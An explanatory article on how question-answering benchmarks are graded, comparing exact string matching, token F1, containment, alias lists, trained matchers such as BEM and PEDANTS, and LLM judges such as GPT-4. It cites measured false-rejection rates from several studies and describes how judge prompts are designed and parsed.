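# Grading question-answering accuracy with GPT-4 and other language models, compared with exact string matching

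## What is being graded, and how does string matching score it?

In artificial intelligence, question answering is the task of correctly answering questions in ordinary language. Researchers compare question-answering systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with an answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct. This is called the gold answer, or reference. The system being tested receives a question and returns a candidate answer. A grader then compares the candidate answer with the gold answer and marks it correct or wrong. The system's accuracy is the percentage of its answers marked correct.

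People grade small samples themselves. But the larger benchmarks have thousands of questions, and a research group may want to score many systems on all of them, so grading is usually automatic. For a long time, the grader was a few lines of code that compared two strings of characters. More recently, researchers have also used a large language model (LLM) such as OpenAI's GPT-4 as an "LLM judge", prompting it to judge whether the candidate is correct given the gold answer.

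Both kinds of grader make false rejections, marking a correct answer wrong, and false acceptances, marking a wrong answer correct. String comparison has produced false rejections from early on. *Quasar* (2017), which introduced two question-answering datasets, reports that human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the gold answer was "zero".

### Four benchmarks of multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, usually from different documents. An example from the benchmark MuSiQue is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where the currency is the pound sterling, so the gold answer is "pound sterling". These questions are a standard test for agents, which are language models that take several steps, such as searching and reading, before answering. Four benchmarks recur in that work, and their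 creators produced the gold answers in quite different ways.

Crowd workers wrote the questions in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Some were shown the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one linking to the other, and told to ask something that needed both. Others wrote questions comparing two entities from the same list, some of which take a yes or a no. One of the linked-paragraph questions is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" The first paragraph lists a Dave Parker among the team's players, and the second gives the nickname to a David Gene Parker. These are the same man, but if the benchmark stores one form of his name, exact string matching rejects the other. Evaluations usually run on the 7,405 questions of the development set, which has public answers and was set aside for testing during research.

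Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used a program to generate the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. It filled question templates with facts from Wikidata, a database that stores statements as triples of subject, relation and object. Given that Nancy Hanks Lincoln was Abraham Lincoln's mother and James Hanks was her father, a logical rule produces the question "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?", with the answer "James Hanks". The program also checked that the relevant strings occurred in the matching Wikipedia articles. The development set has 12,576 questions. Across the whole dataset, 31.2% of the answers are yes or no, which matters for some of the string metrics below.

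*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) responded to a weakness in both of these. Models could often get a "multi-hop" question right by skipping hops, because the last step alone pointed to a single plausible answer in the supplied text. Trivedi and colleagues took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two of them whenever the answer to the first was a named entity mentioned in the second. They then masked that entity, had trained models attempt the second question, and discarded the pair if the models did too well. Crowd workers rewrote the remaining chains as natural sentences. The development set has 2,417 answerable questions, of which 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

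Bamboogle is much smaller. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 125 two-hop questions that its makers wrote by hand and chose because a popular internet search engine could not answer them. Each question is worth 0.8 of a percentage point, so a grader that wrongly rejects five answers lowers the score by four percentage points.

Chen and colleagues scored their search agent on all four, and newer work such as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA originally required systems to identify the supporting sentences as well as the answer, and gave a joint score for both. Chen and colleagues kept only the question and answer pairs, so the grader checks only the final answer. An agent that reaches "pound sterling" by assuming Giles died in London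 therefore gets full marks.

String matching can accept more wordings of a correct answer when a benchmark stores more gold answers per question. HotpotQA has one per question, either a phrase from a passage or a yes or no, according to *QAScore* (2022). MuSiQue has one main answer and a list of aliases, as shown by the fields in *musique-2hop*, a copy of the two-hop questions that the user bdsaglam uploaded to the data-sharing site Hugging Face. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still scores MuSiQue against the official aliases.

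Ho and colleagues removed questions with several true answers from 2WikiMultiHopQA so that each would have only one, but one true answer can still have several names. Their human volunteers did worse than expected at writing out the chain of facts behind an answer, and they thought this was probably because Wikidata lists several names for a person while the answer key had only one. In December 2020, according to the project's page, *2WikiMultihopQA*, they added identifiers for many of the answers, a file of aliases and a new scoring script. The benchmark now has two answer keys of different strictness, so a score reported only as "exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA" could be based on either.

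### The string metrics

The standard formulas come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an earlier benchmark of single-passage questions. Before comparing two strings, the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* converts them to lower case, then deletes punctuation, then removes the words "a", "an" and "the", and finally reduces any run of spaces to a single space, so "The Beatles!" becomes "beatles".

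Exact match (EM) is 1 if the cleaned candidate and the cleaned gold answer are identical, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let *c* be the number of words in the cleaned candidate, *g* the number in the cleaned gold answer, and *o* the number they have in common, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that are in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that are in the candidate, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

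$$P = \frac{o}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{o}{g}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2o}{c+g}$$

If no word is shared, F1 is 0. Word order plays no part.

Containment match is looser. Jayadas and colleagues define it as 1 if a cleaned gold answer appears as a string anywhere in the cleaned candidate. The candidate must contain the gold answer, not the reverse, so a candidate shorter than the gold answer always fails.

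If a benchmark stores several gold answers for a question, the candidate answer gets its highest score against any of them. The overall score is the average over all questions. In the SQuAD script, an unanswered question counts as 0.

Suppose the question asks for a US state and the gold answer is "California".

| Candidate | After clean-up | EM | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA. | ca | 0 | 0 | 0 |
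| the state of California | state of california | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| not California | not california | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

In the second row, the clean-up removes "the" and leaves three words, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. All three metrics reject the correct answer "CA." Containment accepts the wrong answer "Not California", and token F1 scores it higher than "the state of California" because it has fewer extra words. EM correctly rejects "Not California", but only because it rejects everything on the list. If the benchmark also stored "CA" as an alias, "CA." would pass all three metrics, and the rest of the table would stay the same.

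EM can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones, partly because of how it cleans up strings before comparing them. Deleting punctuation also deletes decimal points, so HotpotQA's answer "79.92 million" becomes "7992 million", and a candidate of "7,992 million", a hundred times too large, counts as an exact match. Deleting punctuation can also stop equivalent strings from matching. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the example of "s-block" and "s block". The first becomes "sblock", which has no word in common with the second. A gold answer that consists only of the letter "A", such as a blood group, would become an empty string. Every candidate contains the empty string, so a check for whether the candidate contains the gold answer would accept any response.

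Containment can misgrade yes/no questions because the letters "no" occur inside "not" and "know". If the gold answer is "no", it accepts "I do not know". This is a serious problem on a benchmark where nearly a third of the answers are yes or no, unless the grader first isolates a short final answer, as Jayadas and colleagues do. HotpotQA's own script addresses a similar problem in token F1. In the version that PyTerrier, a software toolkit for retrieval experiments, adapts from it, F1 is 0 whenever either string is a bare "yes" or "no" and the two are not identical. This rule denies credit to a rambling reply that happens to contain "no", but also to "Yes, both bands had three members" when the gold answer is "yes".

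### From copied spans to written answers

These formulas suited the systems they were designed for, though they look crude now. In SQuAD, every answer is a span, meaning a stretch of text that a crowd worker highlighted in a passage, and the system has to pick a span from the same passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave ease of evaluation as one advantage of this design over free-form answers. The first HotpotQA model worked in much the same way. It chose between "yes", "no" and a span, and if it chose a span, it searched for the most probable one. Such a system cannot output "CA." unless it appears in the passage. When the system finds the right place, it returns mostly the same characters the worker highlighted.

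The remaining disagreement is about where the span should begin and end, and token F1 handles this reasonably well. Trivedi and colleagues mention "Barack Obama" and "President Barack Obama", which have an F1 of 0.8. Collecting more gold answers also helps, and Rajpurkar and colleagues obtained at least two more for each development and test question.

Even so, people who highlight spans do not score 100. Trivedi and colleagues gave the same crowd workers 125 questions from each of three benchmarks, along with the paragraphs, and scored the majority answer from three annotators per question. Average token F1 was 84.5 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. Some of the lost points must come from real mistakes and some from different wording or span boundaries, but token F1 does not distinguish between them. A score of 80 on MuSiQue therefore does not necessarily mean that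 a fifth of the answers were wrong.

String matching works much worse for agents. Chen and colleagues discarded the paragraphs that come with each question and let the agent search Wikipedia instead. The wording of its answer may then come from a page that the question's author never saw, or from parametric knowledge, which the model stored in its weights during training. "British pounds" is a correct answer to the question about Billy Giles, but it shares no whole word with "pound sterling".

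Agents also tend to answer in sentences. In an example from Kamalloo and colleagues, the gold answer is "1995" and the reply is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." EM is 0. The cleaned sentence has seven words, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25. When the gold answer is a single word, a correct reply of *n* words can have an F1 of at most 2/(*n* + 1), so a twenty-word explanation scores below 0.1. Containment accepts the Jordan sentence, but it would also accept a sentence saying that Jordan did not return in 1995.

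*Quasar* offers a reasonable defence of string matching, which is that the metrics are far from perfect but comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. If strict matching lowers every system's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same even though the absolute scores are too low. An equal reduction is plausible when all the systems copy spans from a text, but much less plausible when one agent answers in two words and another in two sentences, since their scores may differ even when their answers are equally correct.

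Training can widen this difference. Chen and colleagues used token F1 as the reward signal from which their agent learned, and such a reward favours answers worded like the gold ones. A rival model that runs on a prompt alone has had no such practice, so part of any gap in EM between the two could be a gap in phrasing. (Partial credit seems to help the learning itself. When Jayadas and colleagues trained a small model with three different rewards, the one based only on EM gave the worst results, even as measured by EM.)

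The common remedy is to have the agent put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box or an answer tag, and to grade only that text. This removes most of the surplus words, though "British pounds" still fails. It also makes the score depend on whether the agent followed the format. In the rewards that Jayadas and colleagues define from EM and F1 alone, a run without an answer block scores 0 whatever the agent wrote elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had their agent box its answers and still found EM too strict for open-ended search, so they also reported a second accuracy score, judged by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

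## How often does exact match reject correct answers?

Researchers measure this by having people grade a system's answers, then counting how many of the correct ones EM rejects. The share rejected depends heavily on how the system words its answers. Published figures range from under 10%, for the best systems that copy a phrase from a supplied passage, to over 80%, for a model that replied in whole sentences. Two 2026 measurements on newer models both fall between 40% and 50%.

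### The 2023 study of NQ-Open

The most detailed study is by Kamalloo and colleagues. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the test set of NQ-Open, a benchmark of short factual questions such as "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" Twelve systems answered them. Ten were built for the task, and they searched Wikipedia and returned a short answer. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4, and they relied only on what the model had learned in training. The zero-shot version received only the question, while the few-shot version also received 64 example questions with their gold answers.

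Several systems often gave the same answer, so there were 1,490 distinct answers to grade. Two of the researchers graded all of them without knowing which system had produced an answer or whether it was a gold answer. They could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly because the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time. A third person cast the deciding vote on these.

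The researchers added every accepted answer to the gold list and scored the systems again. This can raise a system's score but not lower it, so it reveals EM's false rejections but not its false acceptances. They also tried three automatic graders: BEM (a small trained classifier described below) and two LLM judges, InstructGPT and GPT-4. Here are the percentages for five of the twelve systems.

| System | EM | BEM | InstructGPT judge | GPT-4 judge | Human |
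|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 46.5 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 51.2 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 55.8 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 73.1 |

Exact match (EM) rejected 82% of the correct answers from zero-shot InstructGPT (58.8 of 71.4 percentage points) and 55% of those from the few-shot version. It rejected 21% to 31% of the correct answers from each of the ten search-based systems. Adding 64 examples to the prompt raised InstructGPT's EM score by 21.3 points but its human-graded accuracy by only 4.4, so most of the apparent improvement came from a change in answer format.

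Human grading also changes the ranking. EMDR² comes first by EM, and the two versions of InstructGPT come last. Few-shot InstructGPT comes first by human grading, although its 2.7-point lead is only eight questions.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with a small adjustment for ties). Twelve systems make 66 pairs. EM puts 39 of them in the same order as the human graders and 25 in the opposite order, and the human scores are tied in the other two, which gives a tau of 0.22. Tau is 0.37 for token F1, 0.70 for BEM, 0.80 for the GPT-4 judge and 0.82 for the InstructGPT judge.

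Most of EM's ranking errors involve InstructGPT, though. Among the ten search-based systems alone, the published scores give a tau of about 0.63. This fits the defence of string matching in *Quasar*, which is that comparisons under a strict metric can still be valid if all the systems answer in a similar style.

The automatic judges ranked the systems much better, but they too often accepted long answers that were wrong. The InstructGPT judge gave zero-shot InstructGPT a higher score than the human graders did, and wrongly ranked it above the few-shot version. The human graders rejected 86 zero-shot answers, 47 of which contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. One of the 47 described at length how Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, though he won it in 1976. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM 18 and GPT-4 only 9.

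GPT-4 also rejected two answers that were identical to a gold answer, and in two other cases it contradicted itself by replying "No, the candidate is correct".

### Why correct answers fail to match

Of the 1,490 distinct answers, 493 were correct according to the human graders but matched no gold answer. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by why they failed to match.

| Cause of the mismatch | Example | Share |
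|---|---|---|
| A few words more or fewer | "Gospel of Luke" and "in the Gospel of Luke" | 11.4% |
| Gold answer inside an explanation | "1995" and a sentence ending "in 1995" | 10.1% |
| Variants of a name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" | 9.3% |
| Synonyms, more elaborate answers, punctuation | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" | 19.5% |
| Incomplete gold lists and compound questions | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a US government monopoly | 20.6% |
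| Different level of detail | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | 15.0% |
| Ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers | "when does the next episode of iZombie air?" | 14% |
| Numbers rounded or expressed differently | "3.97 degrees" and "about 3.99 degrees" | small remainder |

The first four rows make up just over half of the misses. In these, the candidate and the gold answer differ only in wording, so a better way of comparing strings could in principle fix them all.

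Misses caused by incomplete lists are different because the candidate names something that isn't on the list. One question asks for strict nature reserves in the Philippines, and its gold list of six is far from complete. A grader that only checks whether the candidate means the same as a gold answer would reject any other reserve. The same group includes compound questions, which the researchers regard as a special case of multi-hop questions. For example, one question asks when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished. The gold answer is "between 1881 and 1885", and exact match rejected "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885".

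Whether a less detailed answer is correct depends partly on the grading policy. These graders accepted both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date when the 50th star was added to the US flag, and they treated "1524" and "the 16th century" as approximately the same, though a quizmaster might not. Excluding every miss in the rows for level of detail, ambiguity and wrong gold answers would still leave about 70% of the misses. So a stricter grading policy would lower the false rejection rates but leave them high.

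The automatic graders accepted many of the 493 answers, but BEM still rejected 217, the InstructGPT judge 149 and the GPT-4 judge 137. They accepted most of the answers that differed from the gold answer in wording or level of detail. When the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was wrong, they did little better than EM, which makes sense because they received the same gold answers.

### Newer models

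The systems in that study are now outdated, and NQ-Open is not a multi-hop benchmark. Kamalloo and colleagues note that multi-hop questions need a similar analysis. Newer models are also better at following an instruction to answer briefly, so EM might reject far fewer of their answers.

Exact match (EM) still rejects many correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) drew 100 questions each from NQ-Open, HotpotQA and the quiz benchmark TriviaQA. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of the smaller Qwen3-8B, answered them under a prompt that asked for only a concise answer. Human graders labelled 180 of the answers and found 115 correct and 26 wrong. Nearly all the others were refusals to answer. EM rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. These rejections came from paraphrases,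 incomplete lists of gold answers and partly wrong gold answers, much as in 2023.

This is a small sample, but a much larger one gives a similar figure. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected riddles in 51 languages, each with one short gold answer, and had 28 model configurations solve them, including versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Native speakers graded more than 68,000 distinct answers, and a pair of LLM judges graded most of the rest. EM had rejected about 47% of the answers ultimately graded correct. For all but the smallest model, the full grading raised accuracy to between 64% and 166% above the model's EM score, which means that EM had rejected between 39% and 62% of each model's correct answers.

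The gains were generally larger for weaker models, so EM exaggerated the differences between models. Some models also changed rank. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended thinking was fifth by EM and third after the full grading.

The 47% probably overstates the problem for a benchmark such as HotpotQA. Answers to riddles about local culture often have alternative names, and EM in this study ignored capitalisation but skipped the rest of the usual text normalisation.

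Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested eight open models on about 1,000 questions each from two multi-hop benchmarks, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and two other datasets. They gave the models the relevant passages and left out yes/no questions. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B had an EM of 7.1% and Gemma 2 9B had 56.4%, a gap of 49 points. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged the answers instead, Mixtral scored 84.6% and Gemma 88.7%, a gap of 4 points.

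On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same two models scored 6.9% and 52.7% by EM, but 66.4% and 68.6% by the judge. If the judge's scores are about right, EM mainly measured whether a model gave its answer without surrounding text.

The researchers checked the judge against human labels for 1,288 answers. Its verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, compared with 0.40 for token F1 and 0.22 for EM. EM's correlation measures agreement on individual answers, unlike its identical tau on NQ-Open, which measures agreement on the ranking of systems. The correlation for EM may be too low, because the human-labelled sample seems to contain too many of the answers on which EM fails. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample was an exact match, although the model had an EM of 61.0% on one of the four datasets and 34.2% on another.

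### Containment and longer answer lists

Containment match is the simplest fix for exact match when systems answer in sentences. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, had people grade five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The researchers also scored the answers automatically, using EM for the one system that gives short answers and containment match for the four language models, including GPT-4.

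Even with containment, GPT-4 scored 61.8% on Natural Questions, against 78.8% under human grading. The other three language models each scored about 15 points lower than under human grading, and on TriviaQA all four scored 7 to 8 points lower. String matching and human grading put the systems in the same order on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions only the short-answer system and ChatGPT-3.5 change places. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these scores that the two methods rank the systems quite differently.

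Containment also accepts some wrong answers. In Feng and colleagues' sample, it reduced the number of rejected correct answers from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones. Measured accuracy rose from 47.5% with EM to 69.5%, closer to the 81.6% found by human grading.

False acceptances matter more when a system gives more wrong answers. Suppose containment rejects 17% of correct answers and accepts 8% of wrong ones, roughly as in this sample. A system that is right 90% of the time would then score about 75%. One that is right 30% of the time would score about 30%, which is accurate only because the wrongly accepted answers would roughly offset the wrongly rejected ones.

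Another option is to improve the gold answers. In CuratedTREC, a benchmark based on a question-answering competition of the early 2000s, they are regular expressions, search patterns that can cover many variants of a name or date. When Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment on 444 of its questions, the patterns ranked seven systems as the human graders did, except for the order of the two versions of InstructGPT. But scores were still 9.9 points too low on average, and somebody has to write a pattern for every question.

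A program can add aliases with less effort. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) looked up gold answers in Freebase, a large database of facts about named things, and added all the aliases it listed. For TriviaQA, they used aliases from Wikipedia instead. The only gold answer to one question about the chief executive of Apple was "Timothy Donald Cook". With the aliases added, "Tim Cook" also counts as correct.

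Adding aliases raised EM modestly. On Natural Questions, the average number of gold answers per question rose from 1.7 to 13, but EM rose only from 34.9% to 36.4%. EM rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are named entities, and by 0.7 points on SQuAD. The researchers checked 150 answers that EM had newly accepted and found that 145 were correct.

Variants of a name caused only 9.3% of the misses on NQ-Open, which helps explain why the gain there was so small. A database of entities has no aliases for "a virtual reality simulator" or for a date. An alias can also be wrong for a particular question. For a SQuAD question about the nickname of Everton football club, the gold answer is "the people's club", but the expanded list would also accept "Everton F. C."

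### Trained matchers: BEM and PEDANTS

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trained a model to judge whether a candidate answer can replace the gold answer. By their definition, it can if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. A fuller answer may therefore replace a terse one even if the terse one could not replace the fuller one. The judgment also depends on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring.

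Human raters applied this definition to answers from SQuAD that were not exact matches and accepted 55% of them. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 9,090 of the rated examples to predict the raters' verdict from the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer. The trained model is called BEM, short for BERT matching.

On the test examples, BEM agreed with the raters about 90% of the time. Token F1 agreed 76% of the time with an acceptance cutoff of 0.5, and 83% with the cutoff that worked best on the training data. None of the test examples was an exact match, so EM rejected them all, and its 55% agreement is just the share that the raters also rejected.

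Scoring whole systems gives a fairer comparison. For three systems that copy spans from a passage, EM was 7 to 12 points below human grading, while BEM was within 1.4 points of it. BEM also depended less than token F1 on the number of gold answers. Using all the available gold answers (three on average) instead of one raised token F1 by about 7.5 points and BEM by about 4. This lower dependence is useful for HotpotQA, which has only one gold answer per question.

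However, BEM learned from copied spans, and Bulian and colleagues warn that it tends to accept extra details that a generative model has made up. The 18 unsupported InstructGPT answers it accepted on NQ-Open are examples.

In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) drew on the practice of quiz organisers, who have judged short answers for decades. They adapted seven rules from the quiz organisation NAQT, the television programme *Jeopardy!* and an earlier competition for question-answering systems. For example, one rule allows widely known aliases, and another requires exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation.

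The grader PEDANTS works in two stages. First, simple statistical classifiers predict the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and which rule applies. A final classifier then uses these predictions, the word overlap and the words themselves to decide whether the candidate answer is correct. The training data included the examples from Bulian and colleagues and others that GPT-4 generated.

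The first stage lets PEDANTS treat the same overlap differently in different cases. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5, and so does "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021". The first answers a "who" question and falls under the alias rule, so it should pass. The second answers a "when" question about a specific date, so it should fail. (The graders of NQ-Open accepted "1960" for "July 4, 1960", so the two studies apply different standards.)

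PEDANTS needs only 5 megabytes and no graphics processor. In Li and colleagues' tests, its judgments matched people's more consistently across datasets than EM's did, and it ranked the systems correctly on four of six datasets. Its main weakness is its limited vocabulary. If "chilly" did not appear in its training data, it cannot match the word to "cold" and falls back on counting shared words.

### The case for keeping exact match

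Even so, exact match and token F1 remained the norm for years. Li and colleagues looked at 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models and found that 12 used one or the other.

EM costs nothing and takes almost no time. Li and colleagues timed several graders on 10,000 answers. EM took three seconds, PEDANTS took one minute, and GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. If researchers trained three models for three passes over 10,000 examples, grading every answer with GPT-4 would take 21 hours and cost about $1,000.

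Prices have since fallen. Feng and colleagues put the 2026 cost of a simple LLM judge at $0.0008 per answer, or about $8 for 10,000. That is affordable for a final evaluation, but the cost adds up when a model produces millions of answers in training.

EM is also repeatable. Anyone with the same answers, gold list and clean-up code gets the same score, even years later and without access to a company's model. A commercial judge model can change when its provider updates it. When an EM result is surprising, a researcher can see why by comparing the two strings.

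EM rarely accepts a wrong answer. Direct evidence for this is limited, because Kamalloo and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both counted exact matches as correct from the start. EM accepted none of the 26 wrong answers in Feng and colleagues' sample, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in ten. In their later comparison of eight graders, the rate was about 1% for EM, while BEM and PEDANTS erred mainly by being too lenient.

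Li and colleagues found that EM agrees well with people on short answers to NQ-Open and HotpotQA questions, using answers from GPT-3.5 and two smaller models. But overall agreement can hide a high rate of false rejections if many answers are wrong, because rejecting a wrong answer counts as agreement. If a system is right 30% of the time and EM rejects 42% of its correct answers, EM still agrees with people on 87% of all answers. With the same rejection rate, agreement falls to 62% for a system that is right 90% of the time, so EM becomes a worse grader as systems improve.

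Accepting every exact match and sending only the remaining answers to an LLM judge keeps most of these advantages. Ho and colleagues (2025) recommend this after finding that it gave almost the same scores as judging every answer. It saves money, and it would have prevented GPT-4 from rejecting the two NQ-Open answers that were identical to a gold answer. However, EM's false acceptances, such as "7,992 million" for "79.92 million", would still count as correct.

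## How does a language model decide that two answers mean the same?

A short program inserts the question, the gold answer and the candidate answer into a fixed grading prompt. The LLM judge writes a reply, and the program extracts the verdict from it.

A language model grades an answer by generating text, with no separate procedure for comparing meanings. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given all the text so far. If the prompt specifies the letter A for "correct" or B for "incorrect", the verdict is whichever letter the model produces. Whether "British pounds" passes for "pound sterling" therefore depends partly on the prompt and partly on what the model learned in training about currencies and about marking answers.

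### From prompt to verdict

Early prompts were very short. In a 2023 study of NQ-Open, Kamalloo and colleagues listed the question, the gold answer and the candidate, then asked "Is candidate correct?" The prompt didn't define "correct", so the standard depended entirely on the model.

Chen and colleagues gave more guidance in the judge prompt for their multi-hop agent. The judge receives a list of gold answers and two criteria. The candidate answer may differ in wording but should be "semantically same for the question", and it only has to match one answer on the list. One call to the judge can therefore check a candidate against all the aliases of a MuSiQue answer.

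Many prompts also contain worked examples. Ho and colleagues used six, each with a question, a gold answer, a candidate answer and the right label. In one, "American" is marked correct for a question about a singer's nationality, although the gold answer is "United States".

The best-known grading prompt comes from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines three grades. A correct answer fully contains the gold answer and doesn't contradict it. An incorrect answer contradicts the gold answer, even hesitantly. Anything else counts as not attempted. The prompt illustrates these grades with 14 answers to a single question about the names of Barack Obama's children. Here are six of them, some shortened.

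| Candidate | Grade |
|---|---|
| sasha and malia obama | correct |
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | correct |
| Malia. | incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan. | incorrect |
| One of them is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | not attempted |
| I don't know. | not attempted |

After the examples, the template gives rules about numbers, omitted details and misspelt names. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 of each grade, they disagreed with only two of the grades. In another of their checks, however, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of them wrongly. Those 15 errors were only 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the rejections. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests how well models search the web for recent news, uses the same template to grade answers.

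In SimpleQA, the judge replies with a single letter, but Chen and colleagues have the judge write a rationale before its verdict. A rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first, because each token depends on the text before it. Researchers can also read the rationale when a verdict looks odd, though it makes each reply longer and so more expensive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) uses a SimpleQA-style prompt with and without step-by-step reasoning.

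The grader for BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test browsing agents on hard-to-find facts, also extracts the final answer. It receives the agent's whole response, copies out the answer, explains whether it differs meaningfully from the gold answer, and ends with a yes or a no. An agent can therefore still get credit for a right answer that isn't in a box. *FrugalRAG* (2025), which trains agents on multi-hop questions, uses the same layout with looser rules.

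The program then has to find the verdict in the reply, which is easier if the reply has a fixed format. Chen and colleagues use JSON, a standard data format with named fields. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), the last line of the judge's reply gives the verdict between vertical bars. Here "yes" means the response contains a factual mistake, the opposite of its meaning in BrowseComp.

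Small inconsistencies can cause errors when a program parses the grader's reply. The SimpleQA template first calls for one of the words "CORRECT", "INCORRECT" and "NOT ATTEMPTED", and a few lines later for only a letter. A parser that took the first capital A, B or C in the reply would read "CORRECT" as C, the code for "not attempted". In the NQ-Open study, GPT-4 replied "No, the candidate is correct", which contradicts itself, so a parser can't determine the intended verdict.

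Researchers also need a rule for replies from the grader that the program can't read. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses GPT-5-mini as the grader and counts such replies as "not attempted", so a grader failure looks like a refusal by the system under test. The program could instead call the grader again or count the answer as wrong.

Two settings outside the prompt can also change the verdict. One is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA*, a public implementation of the benchmark, follows OpenAI's in using GPT-4o as the grader at a temperature of 0.5, so a borderline answer may pass in one run and fail in the next. The other is the choice of grader. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can fall back on the model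 under test to grade its own answers. According to UK AISI's *model graded* documentation page, users can prevent this by requiring a separate grader.

### Why the judge needs the question

Two strings can be equivalent as answers to one question but not to another. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) rewrote a question asking for the two main factions in the English Civil War to ask for just one of them. If the gold answer is "Royalists and Parliamentarians", the candidate "Royalists" is only half of the answer to the original question but fully answers the new one.

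They also removed key details from some questions so that nobody could answer them without first asking for clarification. For these questions, their GPT-5 judge marks such a request as correct and any specific answer as wrong. The same reply could therefore be marked right or wrong depending on whether the question includes those details.

The question also shows which parts of the gold answer matter. In one SimpleQA example, the question is in which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters legally married. The gold answer gives the season, episode number and title, but either the numbers or the title would be enough. In another example, the question is in which city OpenAI has its headquarters. The gold answer is "San Francisco, California", and the grader should accept "San Francisco" because the question is only about the city.

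A judge that sees the question may answer it and then compare the candidate answer with its own instead of the gold answer. The BrowseComp prompt explicitly forbids this. Ho and colleagues also gave their judges the passage the system had answered from, for use in ambiguous cases, but the judges agreed with people somewhat better without it.

### Boundary cases

Most pairs of answers are easy to grade. To find the hard ones for *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the original SimpleQA grader mark each response ten times at a high temperature, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The grader was inconsistent about answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and partial refusals. Haas and colleagues revised the grader's prompt to address these cases, lengthening it from 963 to 1,124 words.

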